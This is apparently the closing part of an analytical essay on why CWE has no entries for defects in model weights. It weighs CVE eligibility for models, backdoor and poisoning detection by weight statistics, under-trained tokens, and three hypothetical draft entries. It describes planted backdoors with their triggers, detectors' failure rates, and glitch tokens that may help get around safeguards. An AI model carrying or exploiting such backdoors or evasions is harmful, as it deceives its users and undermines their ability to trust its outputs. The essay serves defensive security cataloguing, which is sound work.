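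Version 5.0 followed on October 28, 2026, with 16 new weaknesses and a total of 956. MITRE's list of changes shows no new members in the AI-specific group, where a weakness in a model's weights would presumably belong. It does show a change in the companion group's membership, which covers general software weaknesses in AI products. One new entry, CWE-1461, is about chip designs that behave differently in simulation than in the finished implementation. Version 5.0 also introduced separate lifecycle phases for AI, for recording when a weakness arises and when developers can detect or mitigate it.

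The lack of a catalogue might be temporary. MITRE expects to update its AI group frequently, and MITRE's *CWE Community WGs & SIGs* describes a working group that finds and fixes gaps in the coverage of AI. CWE has already expanded from software to hardware, with help from chip companies and universities. It now includes defects unrelated to source code, such as hardware that misbehaves in exceptionally cold conditions (CWE-1351).

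### Whether models should have CVE records

CWE draws its real-world examples from CVE, so it matters whether a model can have a CVE record. Under the CVE Program's definition, a vulnerability results from an exploitable weakness in a product and harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of some component. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that this definition usually applies to the software around a model and hardly ever to the weights.

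NVIDIA's clearest case is malicious code that runs when someone loads a model file saved in Python's pickle format. Converting the same weights to a safe format removes the danger, so the fault is in the format and the software that reads it.

NVIDIA compares query-based attacks on models to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts a database's contents one bit at a time through chosen queries. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the application that lets the queries through. In NVIDIA's view, the application, not the model, is likewise at fault when attackers use queries to copy a model, recover its training data or make it misclassify an image.

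It proposes two tests for a model-level record:

1. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that a CVE number would help users identify and fix it?

NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no, except when someone has deliberately trained a backdoor into a model. The poisoned weight file is a distinct object that users can track, so a CVE record may be worthwhile, although NVIDIA thinks checking where the data and weights came from is often better.

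The first test depends on what "intended function" means. If it means only multiplying the matrices correctly, no model fails, including one that classifies a stop sign with a white square on it as a speed limit sign. If it means giving the answers that users reasonably expect, many models fail, with or without a backdoor. The SQL analogy avoids this ambiguity because a database has a precise specification, which an image classifier lacks.

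The second test is more convincing, but it is an argument only against CVE records. NVIDIA objects that a record for one model would merely restate that all models are susceptible to some family of attacks. CWE exists to describe problems that many products share, so someone could accept NVIDIA's whole argument and still want a CWE entry for backdoors.

The CVE Program published "CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities" as guidance in February 2025. By October, its AI working group had also drafted a playbook for organisations that release AI products, according to CVE Board minutes (2025). The draft focused on issues such as prompt injection and bugs in how software loads models. The group emphasised that most issues arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves. This is close to NVIDIA's position but allows for exceptions.

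*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) points out that many important reports of bias in models don't meet the CVE definition. For example, a model that rates women's job applications lower than equally good ones from men has a serious problem, but there may not be an attacker. The paper proposes the broader term "flaw" for unexpected behaviour outside a model's defined intent and scope, and adapts the process for reporting software vulnerabilities to cover flaws. Developers would have to state what a model is for, since otherwise nobody could tell what falls outside its scope. A record of a flaw would describe what the model does and need not identify the weights responsible.

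Few CVE records concern models directly. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used AI agents to classify about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 and found that about 2,000 (1.57%) were relevant to AI. Two thirds of these described traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, such as bugs in machine-learning libraries. The other 670 or so (0.52% of all records) involved attacks on the AI itself. These need not be defects in weights, because a product that is open to prompt injection can also count.

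### Lists of attacks and faults

There are plenty of other lists of what can go wrong with AI, but they sort different things. A backdoor that makes a model misread stop signs with a white square would appear in them as follows:

| List | What it sorts | How it would describe the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning | Attacks | A poisoning attack |
| OWASP's AI Exchange | Threats, grouped partly by when they occur | A threat during development |
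| Taxonomies of machine-learning faults | Developers' mistakes | Unchecked training data |
| Flaw reports | Unexpected behaviour of a particular model | The model misreads stop signs that carry a white square |

Threat lists like OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of a guide from a non-profit software security group, are useful but don't catalogue defects. OWASP's list identifies data preparation and model training as places where an attacker can get in, and describes what developers should protect there. This helps a company that trains its own model, but someone who has downloaded a finished model can't go back and protect the training data.

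Maugeri sorted the adversarial records by NIST's taxonomy and found that even this list of attacks has some categories with few reported cases. Fault taxonomies are closer to CWE because they name mistakes such as an unsuitable loss function or arrays of the wrong shape. Many of these mistakes are in the training code, where an ordinary code analyser may find them. By the end of training, a mistake may have affected millions of weights, and very different mistakes can produce equally inaccurate models.

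### Neuron order

Hidden neurons can be in any order, so a catalogue can't describe a defect as a large number in row 5, column 17. This alone doesn't rule out a catalogue, because source code has a similar freedom. A programmer can rename `tty` to `device` or move the driver function to another file without removing the null-pointer bug. The checker still finds it because it analyzes how two uses of the same variable are related.

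Weight analysts can do something similar with row sums or singular values, which don't depend on the order of the hidden neurons. Some positions also have a fixed meaning, since each row of a classifier's final layer belongs to a known class and each row of a language model's embeddings belongs to a known token. A catalogue could describe defects using these quantities and positions.

The rules of C give every expression a meaning, so the test `if (!tty)` checks for a null pointer whatever the program is for. A largest singular value of 9 has no such fixed meaning, and may reflect a backdoor, a simple legitimate task or a high learning rate. Neuron order makes defects harder to describe, but it doesn't explain why nobody has catalogued the patterns that don't depend on it.

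### Architectures and training recipes

Weight patterns also change with the architecture and how the model was trained. The row-sum test works well on GoogLeNet but fails on PreactResNet-18, and detectors trained on ordinary LoRA adapters can fail on AdaLoRA adapters.

CWE can handle a good deal of variation. It has a field for applicable platforms, and many of its variants apply only to one language or framework, such as J2EE or ASP.NET. A catalogue of weight defects could likewise have one variant for classifiers with non-negative features and another for LoRA adapters.

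This works for programs because a user normally knows which language a program is in, and one rule covers all programs in that language. Knowing a network's architecture isn't enough. Lelle's norm test, for example, was also sensitive to an adapter's rank and random seed. A platform field can hold "C" or "PHP", but it would be of little use if it had to list the rank, learning rate, number of training steps and seed, because most people who upload a model don't publish all of these.

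Sensitivity to training is a good explanation for why backdoor statistics haven't become catalogue entries, but it doesn't apply equally to all weight patterns. Land and Bartolo, for example, found under-trained tokens in models from many developers using two simple tests.

### Scores without causes

Most weight-based detectors produce a score rather than a description of a mistake, which is what a CWE entry provides. Huster and colleagues could publish the list of weights their linear classifier uses, but nobody could learn from it what had gone wrong.

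However, software security also uses scores. Engler and colleagues ranked suspicious code by a statistic, and CWE accepts imperfect methods of detection. CVE Find's *CWE-1434 Detail*, which covers the weakness of running a generative model with bad settings, suggests checking whether output tokens are distributed as expected, as part of a measure with "moderate" effectiveness. Some CWE entries, such as a missing authorisation check, also depend on what the developers intended, which a tool may be unable to work out.

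A score helps describe a defect only if a person can get from it to a statement about the program. When Engler's checker gave a high score to the rule "lock A protects variable B" and found one exception, a programmer could read the code and decide whether the rule was real. With a poisoned model, the inspector has to find the trigger by some means other than the score. At present, a score could fill in a catalogue entry's detection field but not its description. Methods that split a network into parts, or adapters that make a model describe its own changes, could supply that description if they become reliable.

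### Few cases outside the laboratory

CWE's founders could draw on PLOVER, a collection of vulnerabilities that people had found in real products. But researchers made nearly all the poisoned models in the detection literature themselves. A catalogue based on these models might mainly record researchers' habits, such as pasting a coloured polygon into a picture or making a model write "HACKED".

A lack of real cases has not always kept a weakness out of CWE. MITRE included CWE-1434 even though, according to the entry's notes, it had no clear observed examples in CVE as of version 4.18. The notes suggest that the weakness may be under-reported. Poisoned models could also be under-reported, partly because of how CVE records are filed. If the prevailing advice is to file them against applications, there will be few records about models, however common the defects are.

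A shortage of real cases can't be the whole reason there is no catalogue. Under-trained tokens occur in widely used public models, and nobody planted them. If the shortage were the main obstacle, these tokens would be an obvious first entry, yet they aren't among CWE's four AI-specific weaknesses. The shortage does matter a great deal for backdoors, because without real cases we don't know which patterns attackers would produce.

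### Harmless and harmful behaviour

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot to answer in French whenever a message begins with "FR-1", and explains this in the manual. Another company does the same but keeps the trigger secret. With the same training data and settings, the two models could have identical weights. Most people would call the behavior a backdoor only in the second model, because its users don't know about it, and what users know isn't in the weight file.

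Software also has defects that are defined by behaviour, and MITRE still lists them in CWE. CWE-912, Hidden Functionality, covers features that a product's users don't know about, and CWE-511, Logic/Time Bomb, covers code that does harm once a certain condition holds, much like a neural network backdoor that is activated by a trigger. Both entries are useful although neither specifies what the code has to look like.

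A defect in a neural network is hard to define by its weights. A null pointer is an unusually easy case because the rules of C connect a visible pattern directly to a failure. In a network, whether a pattern in the weights causes a failure depends on the rest of the model. The same large weight may be essential in one network and have no effect in another, where the feature it multiplies is always zero. If a backdoor is cryptographically undetectable, no quick check of the weights can reliably identify it, although a useful description may still exist for backdoors in typical deep networks.

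The known weight patterns probably haven't become entries because they are evidence of a defect, with varying reliability, whereas a CWE entry describes the defect itself. Under-trained tokens seem much closer to a CWE entry than the other patterns do, because a token the model never learned to use is a defect by almost anyone's standard, whatever the model is for.

### Repairs

NVIDIA describes CVE records as a way to track discrete, fixable weaknesses. A programmer can fix the Linux driver by moving one check, but repairing weights is usually harder. Suppose a classifier's row of weights for a backdoor's target class is an outlier, and an inspector halves every weight in that row to weaken the backdoor. Ignoring biases, an ordinary picture of that class that used to score 6 for the right class and 4 for the next best now scores 3 and 4, so the model misclassifies it. Bushnaq and colleagues'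 hand edit of a language model also had more side effects than training an adapter did.

It can also be hard to tell which models need the repair. A CVE record for a software library lists the affected versions, but a poisoned base model may have thousands of fine-tuned copies, and the backdoor may no longer work in some of them. Someone would have to test each copy, ideally with the trigger.

These are good reasons to doubt that CVE records would work smoothly for models. They apply less to CWE, which includes defects that nobody can patch in a product already in use. CWE-1248 covers physical defects in semiconductors, and CWE-1277 covers firmware that cannot be updated. A company can replace a poisoned model, much as it would a defective chip.

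### Three draft entries

One way to test these explanations is to write the missing entries. The drafts below are hypothetical and don't come from MITRE or the researchers who studied the patterns. "Empty" means the evidence so far doesn't support filling in the field.

| Field | Outlying target-class row | Under-trained token | Adapter with a concentrated spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | One class's row in the final layer has an unusually high average weight | The vocabulary contains a token that the model never learned to use | One direction accounts for an unusually large share of the weight change |
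| Underlying mistake | Empty | The tokenizer's training text differs from the model's | Empty |
| Applicable platforms | Some image classifiers with non-negative final features | Language models with a fixed vocabulary | Some LoRA adapters; the best layer depends on the base model |
| Mode of introduction | Poisoned training data, if there is a backdoor | Building the tokenizer separately from the model | Poisoned fine-tuning data, if there is a backdoor |
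| Common consequences | Empty | False or garbled text, and possibly help in getting around safeguards | Empty |
| Detection method | Dixon's Q-test, which caught 98% of poisoned models in one test and 64% in another | Length or direction of the token's row, then a prompt to confirm | Five statistics of the update, with 97% accuracy on one collection and AUCs of 0.37 to 0.60 on another |
| Demonstrative example | A model trained on pictures with a coloured polygon | A prompt that contains " SolidGoldMagikarp" | An adapter that writes "HACKED" |
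| Observed example | Empty | Tokens in GPT-2, Llama 3 and other public models, though CWE normally cites CVE records | Empty |
| Potential mitigation | Empty, apart from replacing or retraining the model | Train both on similar text, or remove unused tokens | Empty, apart from discarding the adapter |

The outlying row has no underlying mistake because the pattern also occurs in clean models. An entry that listed the consequence as "attacker controls the output" would be false for those models, and changing it to "none, or attacker controls the output" would make it too vague to be useful.

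The same fields are empty for the adapter, for a slightly different reason. A dominant direction may reflect a simple rule, but plenty of harmless fine-tuning also teaches a simple rule, such as always answering in lower case. Lelle's experiments suggest that a suspicious statistic may also reflect unusual training examples more than a working backdoor.

Only the under-trained token fills almost every field of a CWE entry. It resembles CWE-457, Use of Uninitialized Variable, because the model reads a row of numbers that training never properly set. The draft's main weakness is that the security consequences seem modest. That may not rule it out, because CWE also lists code-quality problems such as dead code (CWE-561) and excessive complexity (CWE-1120). Someone proposing the entry would still have to show that such tokens have caused harm in real products, or persuade MITRE that a demonstrative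 example is enough.

The other two drafts improve considerably if they describe the backdoor and treat the weight pattern as a way to detect it. The description might then be "the product uses a model that behaves differently when a hidden trigger is present". The mistake would be training on data that outsiders can alter, or accepting weights from an unknown source, without adequate checks. As a consequence, an attacker could choose some of the model's outputs. Mitigations would include verifying where the data and weights came from. The AI lifecycle phases in version 5.0 seem well suited to such an entry.

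The entry would list Dixon's Q-test, the five adapter statistics, trigger inversion and litmus patterns under detection methods, each with a note on where it works and how often it fails. The entry would remain valid even if attackers learned to evade all of these tests, just as CWE-476 doesn't depend on any particular null-pointer checker.
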